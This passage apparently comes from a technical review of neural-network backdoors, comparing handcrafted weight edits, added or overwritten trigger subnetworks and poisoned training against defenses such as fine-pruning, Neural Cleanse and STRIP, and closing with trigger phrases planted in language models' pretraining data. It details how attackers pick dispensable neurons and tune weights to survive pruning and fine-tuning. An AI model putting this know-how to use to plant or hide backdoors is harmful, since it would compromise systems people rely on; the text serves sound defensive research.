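The attacker is either a company that trains a classifier for a customer or someone who downloads a public network, edits it and uploads it again. The attacker can change the weights but not the architecture. Hong and colleagues take a few neurons whose responses have little effect on the rest of the network, strengthen those responses and connect them to the target class.

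They begin with the convolutional layers, where they look for dispensable filters by silencing one channel at a time and measuring accuracy on a small set of images. They could manipulate about 90 percent of the filters individually without losing more than 5 percent accuracy. These filters aren't necessarily unused, since several may do the same job and compensate for the loss of any one. They then replace a few dispensable filters, typically one to three in the first layer, with filters that match the trigger, because a filter responds strongly to an image patch that resembles it. In later layers, they match the new filters to the average difference that the trigger makes to the previous layer's output.

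In the fully connected layers, Hong and colleagues consider only neurons they can silence without losing any accuracy on their sample. From these they choose the ones with the largest separation between their activations on clean and triggered images, amounting to 3 to 10 percent of the neurons in each layer. The two sets of activations still overlap a lot, so the researchers change the incoming weights until the separation exceeds 0.99. They also lower each chosen neuron's bias so that it outputs roughly zero on clean images. Finally, they strengthen the weights from these neurons to the target class.

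The network for handwritten digits has a hidden layer of 32 neurons, so 3 to 10 percent is one to three neurons. In a layer of 256, it is about 8 to 26. The smaller figures resemble the two to six compromised neurons that Liu, Lee and colleagues found on average in poisoned networks, but Hong and colleagues chose the percentage themselves. Similarly, a measured separation of 0.99 in these networks would reflect the point at which they stopped adjusting the weights.

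The trained network limits the attacker's options. Hong and colleagues used a watermark as the trigger for their face recognition network. They could not use a small pattern in the corner of the image because no training photograph had recognizable facial content there and the network mostly ignored the edges. Earlier training also affects which filters are dispensable and which neurons already respond a little to the trigger.

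For some networks, including those for CIFAR-10 and faces, Hong and colleagues adjusted the trigger instead of the filters. They searched for a trigger that already produced a large difference in activations at a chosen layer, then edited only the fully connected layers. The backdoor still depends on unchanged convolutional filters. Comparing the weights before and after the attack would not show this dependence, but deleting the filters could.

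### Attack success and accuracy

Hong and colleagues tested the method on four datasets: MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 and faces of public figures. They used one fully connected architecture and three convolutional ones. For comparison, they trained networks with triggers added to 5 to 20 percent of the training images.

The handcrafted backdoors succeeded at least 96 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by no more than about three percentage points. These results cover 13 of the 24 pairings of a trained network and a trigger. Hong and colleagues left out the others because the trigger was unsuitable or because neither poisoning nor handcrafting worked.

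Handcrafting also needed far fewer images than poisoning. On CIFAR-10, it reached a 100 percent success rate with 50 images, whereas poisoning needed at least 1,000 altered training images to do comparably well. A handcrafting attacker uses images only to measure how the network responds, so the number needed does not depend on how quickly a network learns a trigger.

### Fine-pruning favors neither method

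Hong and colleagues then applied fine-pruning to their convolutional networks, deleting the filters least active on clean images until clean accuracy fell by 5 percent. The table combines the attack success rates they report before and after pruning.

| Images | Trigger | Poisoned: before → after (%) | Handcrafted: before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 96 → 69 | 100 → 96 |
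| SVHN | Random pattern | 98 → 80 | 99 → 89 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 99 → 95 | 99 → 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 98 → 93 | 97 → 84 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 99 → 96 | 96 → 82 |
| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 100 → 98 | 100 → 81 |

On CIFAR-10, poisoned backdoors lost at most five points, consistent with Veldanda and Garg's finding that some poisoned networks survive fine-pruning almost unchanged. Handcrafted backdoors lost between 9 and 19 points, so placing a backdoor by hand does not automatically hide it from pruning, although an attack that still works 81 percent of the time remains a threat. These results contradict what the SVHN results alone would suggest, that training puts backdoors in filters a defender can remove and that a careful attacker can avoid those filters.

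Another major reason the handcrafted backdoors survived on SVHN is that Hong and colleagues prepared for this kind of pruning. They avoided filters with low activation on clean images, tried the pruning on each filter they inserted, and chose a different one if it was removed. The 96 percent survival rate therefore confirms that their screening worked, but it is not evidence about where backdoors tend to be.

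The screening works because a filter can be active on clean images and still make little difference to the classification. Hong and colleagues look for filters with little effect on accuracy, while fine-pruning deletes filters with low activation, so an attacker can pick filters that are dispensable but still active. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which describes backdoors placed in the dormant neurons of AI agents, similarly cautions that a neuron with little effect on ordinary predictions is a candidate for pruning, but that a given pruning rule may not remove the backdoor.

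For some networks, including the CIFAR-10 ones, Hong and colleagues had optimized the trigger and left the filters alone. This may be why pruning hurt the handcrafted backdoors more there. The optimized trigger could use any filter that responded to it, including filters that barely activate on clean images, and nobody had screened them. But the SVHN and CIFAR-10 rows differ in the images, the network and the construction, so the table can't show which of these reversed the result.

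When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for five passes over the clean test images, the handcrafted backdoors did at least as well as the poisoned ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. For the CIFAR-10 checkerboard, attack success after fine-tuning was 88 percent for the handcrafted network and 82 percent for the poisoned one. After fine-pruning, the figures were 84 and 93 percent. Which backdoor seems better hidden therefore depends on the defense, even with the same images and trigger.

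Oddly, fine-tuning alone reduced the poisoned backdoor to 82 percent, while fine-pruning, which normally includes fine-tuning, left it at 93. The fine-pruning figures probably reflect the deletions much more than any retraining.

The handcrafted backdoors resist fine-tuning because the lowered biases keep their neurons inactive on clean images. Liu and colleagues had given the same reason for the survival of poisoned backdoors, but they were guessing about what training had done, whereas Hong and colleagues made the neurons inactive by design. In their SVHN convolutional networks, the backdoor filters are active on clean images so that they survive pruning, and the backdoor neurons in the fully connected layer are almost inactive so that they survive fine-tuning.

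### One neuron in each layer

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, use a single neuron, or a single filter in a convolutional layer, in each layer before the output. They pick the first neuron at random and change its weights so that it responds only to inputs very close to the trigger. The selected neurons in the following layers amplify its signal and pass it to the target class. The method requires no images. It achieved 100 percent attack success in all ten networks they tested, which ranged from small digit classifiers to large ImageNet networks, and reduced clean accuracy by less than three percentage points.

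By default, clean inputs do not activate the path. Cao and colleagues tested ten networks on at least 10,000 clean images each and found that no image activated the path in nine of them and one image did in the tenth. However, fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. When they expected pruning, they used a version in which clean images also activate the path, but triggered images activate it much more strongly. This version kept a high success rate after pruning. The attacker can therefore choose whether the backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, and dormant ones suggest that the attacker did not expect pruning.

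Deleting any one neuron on the path breaks the default version of the backdoor, so a causal test would find it extremely localized, even though the first neuron was chosen at random. Cao and colleagues note that they could spread the backdoor across several paths, so that a defender would have to delete more neurons.

They also tested Hong and colleagues' attack on MNIST and got a slightly weaker backdoor, with 94.59 percent attack success. The success rate fell as they fine-tuned the network on the full training set for up to 50 passes, and as they pruned more neurons. The pruning result would be expected if they used the fully connected network with 32 hidden neurons, as their reported accuracy suggests. That network has no convolutional filters to screen, and the lowered biases make its backdoor neurons nearly inactive on clean images, so pruning the least active neurons first would remove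 them early.

Cao and colleagues report the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where the success rate of Hong and colleagues' attack falls to 88 percent after fine-tuning and 84 percent after fine-pruning. Hong and colleagues published the same figures for the checkerboard, so these may not be new measurements.

### Side effects of poisoning

Hong and colleagues also looked for three side effects that earlier researchers had associated with backdoored networks, and mostly found them only in the poisoned ones.

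A poisoned network often responds to triggers the attacker never chose. In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed that someone without the original trigger or the training data can construct several alternatives that work. Hong and colleagues applied Sun's method to both poisoned networks and networks with hand-built backdoors, then stamped the resulting triggers on every image in the test set.

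| Network | Success of reconstructed triggers, poisoned (%) | Handcrafted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SVHN | 70–97 | 18–19 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 44–91 | 13 |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 44–47 | 20–23 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 14–18 | 15–16 |

The difference is large in the fully connected networks but disappears in the convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where the reconstructed patterns barely worked for either method. These poisoned networks therefore often have extra triggers, but this search doesn't always find any.

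Training may create backdoors that also respond to patterns slightly different from the trigger, because it favors any detector that separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. If a similar pattern never appears in the training data, training does not penalize the network for responding to it. An attacker who sets the weights by hand can decide how closely an input must match the trigger. Cao and colleagues do this with a threshold on the weighted distance between the image and the trigger.

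Poisoned training also tends to bias a network's errors toward the attacker's target class. Hong and colleagues made ten poisoned and ten handcrafted networks for each of SVHN and CIFAR-10 and tested them on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The poisoned networks tended to assign these images to the target class, but the handcrafted networks did not. Wu and Wang saw the same bias when they disturbed the weights instead of the images, so there is better evidence for this effect of poisoned training than for the extra triggers.

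However, Hong and colleagues may have failed to find these effects in handcrafted networks because of how they searched. Both tests start from a clean image and follow gradients with respect to its pixels. If a ReLU neuron's input is well below zero, small changes to the image leave its output at zero, so the gradient doesn't show how the neuron would behave if it became active. Cao and colleagues prove that, on any input that does not activate their path, the gradients are the same as if the path had been deleted. Hong and colleagues' lowered biases would have a similar effect, so a handcrafted network could have extra triggers that a gradient search would not find.

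The handcrafted networks' accuracy on adversarial examples is consistent with this concern. The handcrafted convolutional network for CIFAR-10 classified about 61 percent of them correctly, compared with 15 percent for the poisoned network. The handcrafting was not meant to make the network resist such attacks, so a weaker search for adversarial examples explains the difference at least as plausibly as a more robust network does. Stamping slightly altered copies of the trigger on clean images would compare the two methods more fairly, because it needs no gradients.

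The third side effect concerns the curvature of the loss, the error that training minimizes. Hong and colleagues estimated this curvature on triggered images, in the direction of weight change where the loss bends most sharply. In the MNIST network with a square trigger, the average was 0.77 for poisoning and 0.01 for handcrafting. With the same trigger on SVHN, the average was slightly higher for handcrafting (17.9) than for poisoning (15.3). The estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 49.6 for the handcrafted SVHN network, nearly three times its average.

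Even a reliable difference in curvature might only reflect how strongly the attacker connected the backdoor to the target class. In a two-class network where the target's score leads by $z$, the usual loss on an image labeled as the target is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and its curvature with respect to the lead is

$$p(1-p), \quad \text{where } p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is about 0.1 for a lead of 2 and 0.00005 for a lead of 10. An attacker who makes the last connection very strong will produce a nearly flat loss on triggered images, regardless of the rest of the network. Training can also produce large leads if it continues long enough.

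### Marks in the final layer

Newer detectors look for backdoors in the last layer of the network. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, explain why training should leave a mark there. Let $f(\hat{x})$ be the activations that a triggered image produces just before the final layer, $w_t$ the target class's weights and $p_t$ the probability the network assigns to the target. The gradient of the loss is

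$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,f(\hat{x})$$

Early in training, $p_t$ is small, so each step adds nearly the full activation pattern, multiplied by the learning rate, to the target's weights. The additions shrink as the network learns the trigger. The target's bias also rises.

The mark varied among the networks that Yu, Fang and colleagues examined. In some, the target class had clearly larger weights than other classes, while in one ResNet-18 the bias had grown instead. A detector based only on the average weight found 64 percent of 1,200 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 11 percent of clean ones. Their detector, which combined many statistics of the final layer, found 97 percent and wrongly flagged less than 1 percent. All 1,200 networks had acquired their backdoors in training, so these rates do not apply directly to handcrafted backdoors.

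A mark in the final layer would be weak evidence that a backdoor was learned, because any backdoor has to connect the trigger to the target class's output so that triggered images score highest for that class. Training creates this connection gradually, and Hong and colleagues create it by increasing the weights to the target class. They kept the altered weights within the layer's existing range and saw no meaningful change in its overall weight distribution. However, Yu, Fang and colleagues compare the classes with one another, which could expose one class's unusual weights even if the layer as a whole looks normal.

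Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feed random activations into the final part of the network and check whether one class receives an unusual share of the responses. They detected 99 percent of more than 6,000 backdoored networks, with 2 percent false alarms. Their collection includes directly modified networks as well as trained ones, but the overall detection rate doesn't measure how well the detector works on a particular kind of direct edit.

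An attacker who controls training can also suppress some traces of the backdoor. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that when a defender fine-tunes networks from ten earlier attacks, the weight changes stand out in a few prominent neurons. The paper's own attack limits this by reducing the weights of the backdoor neurons. A version that tried to do this through poisoned data alone failed, with attack success below 10 percent after a pruning defense. An attacker who only supplies data has much less control over how prominent the backdoor neurons become.

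Handcrafted backdoors have had little independent testing since. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, re-tested 15 defenses against five attacks, none of them handcrafted. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that claims that direct weight edits are stealthy, including those by Hong and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, rest on informal arguments or on evading particular named defenses. These claims don't establish whether other defenses would detect the backdoors.

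## Backdoor subnetworks added to or swapped into a classifier

The handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues use neurons already in the classifier. An attacker can also train a small trigger detector separately, then either add it to the classifier as extra neurons or overwrite some of the existing neurons with it.

### A module beside the classifier

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attach a module called TrojanNet to a classifier without changing the classifier's original weights. The module has four layers of eight neurons, plus one output neuron for each trigger. Its input is a fixed four-by-four-pixel patch of the image, and each trigger is a pattern of 11 bright and five dark pixels in that patch. There are 4,368 such patterns, enough to give every class in a large classifier its own trigger.

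Tang and colleagues describe a backdoored classifier with the formula

$$y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1-h(x))$$

where $f$ is the original classifier's output, $g$ is the output the attacker wants, and $h$ is a trigger detector that ranges from 0 to 1. When $h$ is 0, the result is $f$. When $h$ is 1, the result is $g$.

The actual module does not switch the classifier off. A merging layer adds the two outputs in fixed proportions:

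$$y_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{origin}}$$

Tang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7. Suppose the original classifier gives a stop sign a probability of 0.98 for "stop", 0.01 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning". Without a trigger, the module outputs zeros, so the merged scores are 0.294, 0.003 and 0.003, and "stop" still has the highest score. With the trigger for "speed limit", the module outputs 1 for that class. Its merged score becomes $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.703$, while "stop" stays at 0.294. A final step turns these scores back into probabilities of about 90 percent for "stop" on the clean sign and 98 percent for "speed limit" on the triggered one. The original classifier classifies the sign correctly both times, but it can contribute at most 0.3 to any class's merged score.

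Tang and colleagues add that a classifier trained on poisoned data also implicitly learns $g$ and $h$. This is true of the classifier's behavior but reveals little about its internal structure. Any network that reliably gives the attacker's output on triggered images fits the formula, because one can define $h$ as 1 on those images and 0 on all others, even if no identifiable group of neurons computes $h$.

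Tang and colleagues report that the module has 0.01 percent as many parameters as VGG-16, a widely used convolutional classifier. The share depends on how many triggers the attacker wants. The four hidden layers have 352 weights and biases, and each output neuron adds nine. With an output for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the total is 9,352, or about 0.007 percent of VGG-16's 138 million parameters. A backdoor with one trigger would need only 361 parameters. Tang and colleagues say a smaller module could tell the triggers apart, but they added neurons so that the module would output zeros on ordinary image patches.

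The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time on traffic signs, two face datasets and ImageNet, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. Deleting the module would stop the attack and leave the original classifier intact, so the backdoor is causally localized entirely in the module. The weight footprint is less informative because it is zero if an inspector compares only the weights that the network had before the attack.

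### A second network in the same weights

Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, also use the name TrojanNet for a different construction. They train a classifier so that shuffling its weights in a secret order turns it into a second network that performs another task. Someone who has the secret order must rearrange the weights to activate the second network. A trigger in the input can't activate it, so it is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

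Suppose a layer has two neurons with two weights each, stored as the list (3, −1, 2, 0). In the public network, one neuron uses 3 and −1, and the other uses 2 and 0. If the secret order turns the list into (−1, 0, 3, 2), one neuron in the secret network uses −1 and 0, and the other uses 3 and 2. The two networks use the same four weights, but their neurons compute different things. During training, Guo and colleagues adjust the shared weights to reduce the two networks' total error.

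Sharing weights between tasks hardly affects accuracy. A ResNet-50, another standard convolutional classifier, scored 94.36 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97.96 percent on house numbers when the two tasks shared its weights, compared with 94.45 and 97.94 percent for separately trained networks. Even when four tasks shared one set of weights, each score was within about 0.6 points of that of a network trained on that task alone.

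The secret network shares all of its shuffled weights with the public network, so a map of the weights cannot show where it is. Recording activations in the public network would not help either, because the secret network's neurons exist only once someone has rearranged the weights. The two networks use the weights in different orders, and the attacker can generate the secret order from a password. The experiments did leave one trace that could be located, because each network had its own set of normalization parameters, which rescale activations. Guo and colleagues point out that an inspector could notice the extra sets.

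The second task may not always be stored in the weights themselves. Guo and colleagues found that the weights of many networks trained only on a public task could be rearranged to achieve low error on another task. Nobody had trained those weights for the second task, so much of the ability must come from the choice of order. They also proved that deciding whether a suitable order exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, though some particular networks could be easy to check.

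### Overwriting a path

*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents the Subnet Replacement Attack, which leaves the classifier's architecture unchanged. The attacker trains a very narrow network, usually with one channel per layer, to output roughly zero on clean images and a large number on triggered ones. The attacker then replaces an equally narrow path through the classifier with this network, sets the weights between it and the other channels to zero, and connects its output to the target class. The attacker needs to know the classifier's architecture but not its weights.

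Cutting the links changes far more weights than the detector contains. One of VGG-16's wider layers has 512 input channels, 512 output channels and nine weights for each input-output pair. The new path uses one pair, or nine weights, but to isolate it the attacker must also set the weights of 1,022 other pairs to zero, or 9,198 weights. Over all 13 convolutional layers, the path has 135 weights, while the path and the severed links together have about 70,800, or 0.5 percent of the convolutional weights. Qi and colleagues put the detector at less than 0.05 percent of VGG-16's capacity, a figure that cannot include the severed links.

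They attacked ten separately trained classifiers of each type on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they used one public classifier of each type and overwrote ten randomly chosen paths, one at a time. The attack succeeded at least 99.4 percent of the time in all 70 cases, but the loss of clean accuracy varied a lot.

| Images | Classifier | Smallest loss (points) | Median loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
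| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 1.36 | 3.45 | 65.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 5.85 | 9.37 | 19.30 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 2.27 | 5.68 | 18.35 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 7.78 | 13.56 | 32.91 |

Qi and colleagues highlight 100 percent attack success with a 0.02-point loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that result comes from the best of the ten VGG-16 networks. The median loss is 0.24 points, which is still small. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, they report more than 99 percent attack success with less than 1 percent loss of accuracy. That matches the median loss of 0.67 points when an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the top five. The median loss is 1.28 points when only the top answer counts.

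The ImageNet experiments are the most useful for studying location, because they change the path while keeping the classifier and the detector the same. In VGG-16, attack success was between 99.90 and 99.94 percent for all ten paths. The backdoor works equally well wherever the attacker puts it, so its position is not evidence of where VGG-16 tends to learn backdoors.

A channel's number within its layer means even less. An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Reese and colleagues therefore want detectors that examine weights to give the same answer for any ordering of the neurons. (Guo and colleagues shuffle individual weights, which does change what the network computes.)

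### Small detectors and spare capacity

Qi and colleagues' results show that a trigger detector can be very small, at least for a simple trigger. A fixed patch needs one channel per layer. They used two channels for a printed trigger that a camera might see from different angles and distances. The attack worked on 75 percent of 28 test photographs, and the classifier's ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.4 to 67.2 percent. A photo filter over the whole image was harder still. With three channels, they could get either 92 percent attack success with 63.0 percent clean accuracy, or 18 percent attack success with 70.2 percent clean accuracy.

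A working detector may be larger than necessary. An earlier version of the attack, described in *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), used two channels in six of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers and averaged 96 percent attack success on CIFAR-10, but the later version did better with a one-channel path.

The experiments also show that some large classifiers have spare capacity. Replacing a whole path in VGG-16 barely lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the much smaller MobileNet-V2 loses about nine percentage points. These losses probably overstate what the old path contributed because, as Qi and colleagues note, some of the new errors are false alarms from the detector. They attribute the larger losses to narrower networks. That fits MobileNet-V2, but ResNet-101's narrowest layers have as many channels as VGG-16's. Residual networks like ResNet-101 have shortcuts that carry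 channels past several layers, and Qi and colleagues had to use matching channels on both sides of each shortcut. Overwriting such a channel may therefore disrupt more of the computation.

Guo and colleagues' networks are evidence of spare capacity. Their weights all serve several tasks at once, which suggests that spare capacity does not have to consist of idle neurons. Tang and colleagues' module provides no such evidence because it adds its own neurons.

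Poisoned training need not put a backdoor into one narrow path, even though such a path is sufficient and the network can spare it. Qi and colleagues trained their detector under conditions that do not hold in ordinary poisoning. It had one channel per layer, and its only task was to detect the trigger. A classifier that learns from poisoned images has hundreds of channels in many of its layers, and training can strengthen the response to the trigger in many of them at once. Nothing in training cuts those channels' links to the rest of the network.

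Wang, Hassan and Akhtar (2022), in *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, write that backdoors are hard to detect because an attacker can embed one by manipulating a handful of neurons among millions. The constructions in this section confirm that an attacker can do this, but they don't show that poisoning the training data also embeds a backdoor in only a handful of neurons.

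### Separation and entanglement

Tang and colleagues contrast their module with backdoors that an attacker adds by retraining. They cite earlier work in which silencing the neurons related to a backdoor severely reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, and infer that retraining had entangled the backdoor with the ordinary task. In that earlier attack, the attacker picks a neuron in a trained classifier, designs a trigger that activates it strongly, and then retrains the classifier. The neuron may well have had an ordinary function before the attack. If so, some of the entanglement comes from the attacker's choice of neuron.

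Ordinary poisoning is a better test because the attacker does not pick any neurons. In *TrojanZoo*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) listed the neurons in the layer just before the output that were most active on clean images, and those most active on triggered images. For Gu and colleagues' poisoning attack, about 58 percent of the neurons on each list were also on the other, compared with about 98 percent for a classifier without a backdoor.

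Poisoning therefore produced partial separation in this layer, but less of it is due to neurons that detect the trigger than the measurement suggests. The clean images belong to many classes, while the network assigns nearly all the triggered images to one. Neurons that represent the target class would therefore be more active on triggered images even if the trigger detector were in an earlier layer and shared all its neurons with the ordinary task.

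### Tests against known defenses

Pang and colleagues also tested TrojanNet, which they call ESB, alongside seven other attacks. The table compares TrojanNet with Gu and colleagues' poisoning attack on CIFAR-10. The middle rows give attack success after each defense.

| Measurement | Poisoning | TrojanNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success without a defense (%) | 93.3 | 100 |
| After fine-pruning (%) | 10.4 | 0 |
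| After retraining on adversarial examples (%) | 10.1 | 0 |
| After averaging over noisy copies of the image (%) | 92.8 | 10.9 |
| After shrinking and re-enlarging the image (%) | 91.1 | 10.1 |
| Neural Cleanse anomaly index (above 2 is suspicious) | 3.08 | 0.04 |
| Overlap of reconstructed and real trigger (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Fine-pruning removed TrojanNet completely, reducing its score to zero. This is somewhat surprising because TrojanNet's signal bypasses the last convolutional layer, the one that Liu and colleagues pruned. Pang and colleagues' explanation is that small changes to the modified network can destroy the backdoor. However, the zeros may not be ordinary measurements, since TrojanNet still scored 10.3 percent when the trigger was too faint to work, presumably because the test includes images of the target class.

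Adding noise to the image, or shrinking it and then restoring its size, disables TrojanNet but has almost no effect on the poisoned classifier. When Pang and colleagues made a three-by-three trigger 80 percent transparent, poisoning still succeeded 72 percent of the time, while TrojanNet did no better than chance. Tang and colleagues trained TrojanNet to output zeros for anything except the exact trigger patterns, and it can be so small partly because it has to recognize so little variation. Neither attack tolerates a trigger in the wrong place, and Tang and colleagues needed a separate five-layer network to find triggers elsewhere in the image.

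Trigger reconstruction had the opposite result. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images to it, then flags any class whose pattern is unusually small. It detected the poisoning attack but missed TrojanNet. Tang and colleagues had also found that it missed TrojanNet, but every class in their tests had a trigger, which alone might explain why a method that looks for one unusual class failed. Pang and colleagues used a single target class, and the reconstructed trigger still did not overlap with the real one.

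The search relies on gradients from clean images, and these can also miss handcrafted backdoors. TrojanNet's output neurons use an activation function with slope $s(1-s)$ at output $s$. Tang and colleagues count a clean patch as handled correctly only if every output is below 0.0001, where the slope is also below 0.0001. The search therefore gets almost no gradient from the module and follows the original classifier's gradient instead.

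Qi and colleagues got a similar result when they tried Neural Cleanse on VGG-16 with an overwritten path. In a poisoned network with the same trigger, Neural Cleanse recovered a small pattern in the right place. In the network with the overwritten path, it produced a pattern more than eight times as large that looked like a bird, the target class. This pattern worked about as well on the classifier before the attack, so the search had found ordinary bird features.

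The same backdoor survived fine-pruning, unlike TrojanNet. Its attack success rate went from 97.75 to 99.03 percent, while that of a poisoned network fell from 100 percent to zero. The pruning rate was 95 percent, and clean accuracy dropped to about 70 percent in the network with the overwritten path and 74 percent in the poisoned one. Qi and colleagues explain that they trained only the end of the path to be inactive on clean images, so the path's channel in the last convolutional layer can be active on those images and fine-pruning may spare it. TrojanNet and the overwritten path are both perfectly localized, so localization alone does not determine whether pruning removes a backdoor.

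A defense that examines incoming images does not need to know where the backdoor is. STRIP blends each image with others and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, as it tends to when a trigger is present. At a 10 percent false alarm rate, STRIP caught 89 percent of triggered images for Qi and colleagues' overwritten path and 82 percent for the poisoned network. In Pang and colleagues' tests, at a 5 percent false alarm rate, it caught only 10 percent of triggered images for TrojanNet and 7 percent for poisoning.

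Inspecting individual neurons should work well on backdoors this compact, as long as the right neurons are inspected. Pang and colleagues list no score on TrojanNet for ABS, the neuron stimulation method of Liu, Lee and colleagues. They describe such methods as ineffective or inapplicable because the backdoor is in an added module and the original classifier is unchanged. Tang and colleagues suggested searching for the smallest image pattern that strongly activates each neuron, because a backdoor neuron should need an unusually small one. In a preliminary test on a TrojanNet neuron, the pattern appeared exactly where the trigger goes. But they already knew the neuron belonged to the backdoor, so the test does not show how many false alarms the method would raise in a large classifier.

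An overwritten path might be easier to find from its weights. Ordinary training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so a channel with thousands of zero weights to and from its neighbors would stand out. This check would be less useful on a pruned network, and an attacker could try to avoid it with tiny random values instead of zeros.

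## Language models trained on poisoned text

A backdoor in an image classifier only has to connect a trigger to one of the classes. In a language model, the trigger can activate a whole skill the model already has, such as writing French. Training, rather than the attacker, determines whether the model develops separate components for the backdoor or connects the trigger to components it uses for ordinary text.

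### Latin phrases that change the language

The most detailed evidence comes from GAPERON, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless backdoors in the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns language. Some passages switch from English to French after three particular Latin words, and others switch from English to German after three different Latin words. The trained models make the same switches after these words up to 99 percent of the time.

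*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to find the parts of the models responsible for the switch. The researchers had another language model translate 1,000 English passages, all newer than the training data, into several languages. For each real trigger, they also made ten fake ones in Latin with the same number of tokens in each word. Comparing real triggers with fake ones picks out mostly the components that respond to the particular phrase, whereas comparing them with no trigger would also have picked out every component that responds to stray Latin words.

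To find out where the model recognizes the trigger, Lasnier and colleagues ran a passage with a fake trigger and pasted in the activation that the real trigger had produced at one layer and one token position. They then measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of the French or German continuation. Information about the trigger gathered at its last token within the first 7.5 to 25 percent of the layers, depending on the model and the language. This happened by about the fourth layer in the 32-layer 8B model and took four to seven layers in the deeper 24B model, so recognition may need a roughly fixed number of layers instead of a fixed share of the depth. For the German trigger in the 1B model, however, the information first gathered at a token in the middle of the phrase and reached the last token only around layer 12.

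### Trigger heads and language heads

Lasnier and colleagues next made two lists of attention heads. For the first, they pasted each head's average output on real triggers into runs with fake triggers. For the second, they used no triggers and pasted each head's average output after a French context into runs with an English context, then did the same for German, Italian and Spanish. For each list, they kept the ten heads whose pasted outputs most raised the probability of the foreign-language continuation.

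They compared the lists with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose the trigger heads are numbers 1 to 10 and the language heads are numbers 6 to 15. The lists share five heads and contain 15 different heads, so the index is 5/15, or 0.33. Two lists of ten that share $s$ heads have an index of $s/(20-s)$. Lasnier and colleagues found values between 0.18 and 0.43 for a trigger and its own language, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8B model, they shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random lists of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, and the probability of sharing five or more is below one in a million.

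The Italian and Spanish lists contained many of the same heads as the French and German ones, although no trigger leads to Italian or Spanish. The poisoning therefore did not create these heads. The most strongly shared head in each model also produced similar output after a trigger and after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.37 to 0.80 in five of six comparisons and 0.13 in the sixth, French in the 1B model. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components.

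Random heads are a lenient baseline, however, because both lists rank heads by their effect on the same foreign words. A head near the output that makes French words more likely could appear on both lists regardless of how the model recognized the trigger. A stricter baseline would be the heads that most affect some other choice of words, such as formal or informal English.

The weakest evidence comes from disabling the shared heads. Lasnier and colleagues compared the effect on perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text, with the effect of disabling the same number of random heads. For German, disabling the shared heads raised perplexity by about 0.2 to 50 more than disabling random heads, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. For French, it had no significant effect in the 8B and 24B models. Patching shows that these heads can push the larger models toward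 French, but disabling them doesn't show that the French trigger depends on them.

Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave the models redundant ways of producing French, like the interchangeable detectors in Heimersheim and Nanda's account. The test may also have been too insensitive, because perplexity covers the whole continuation, and after a few French words it is obvious that more French will follow. A model that no longer responded to the trigger would then do badly only on the first words. Counting how often the model still switches to French after the deletions would be a more direct test.

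### From the trigger to the French output

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. They replaced the vectors for the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, which removed the preference for French words. They then restored the original activations one component at a time and measured how much of the preference returned.

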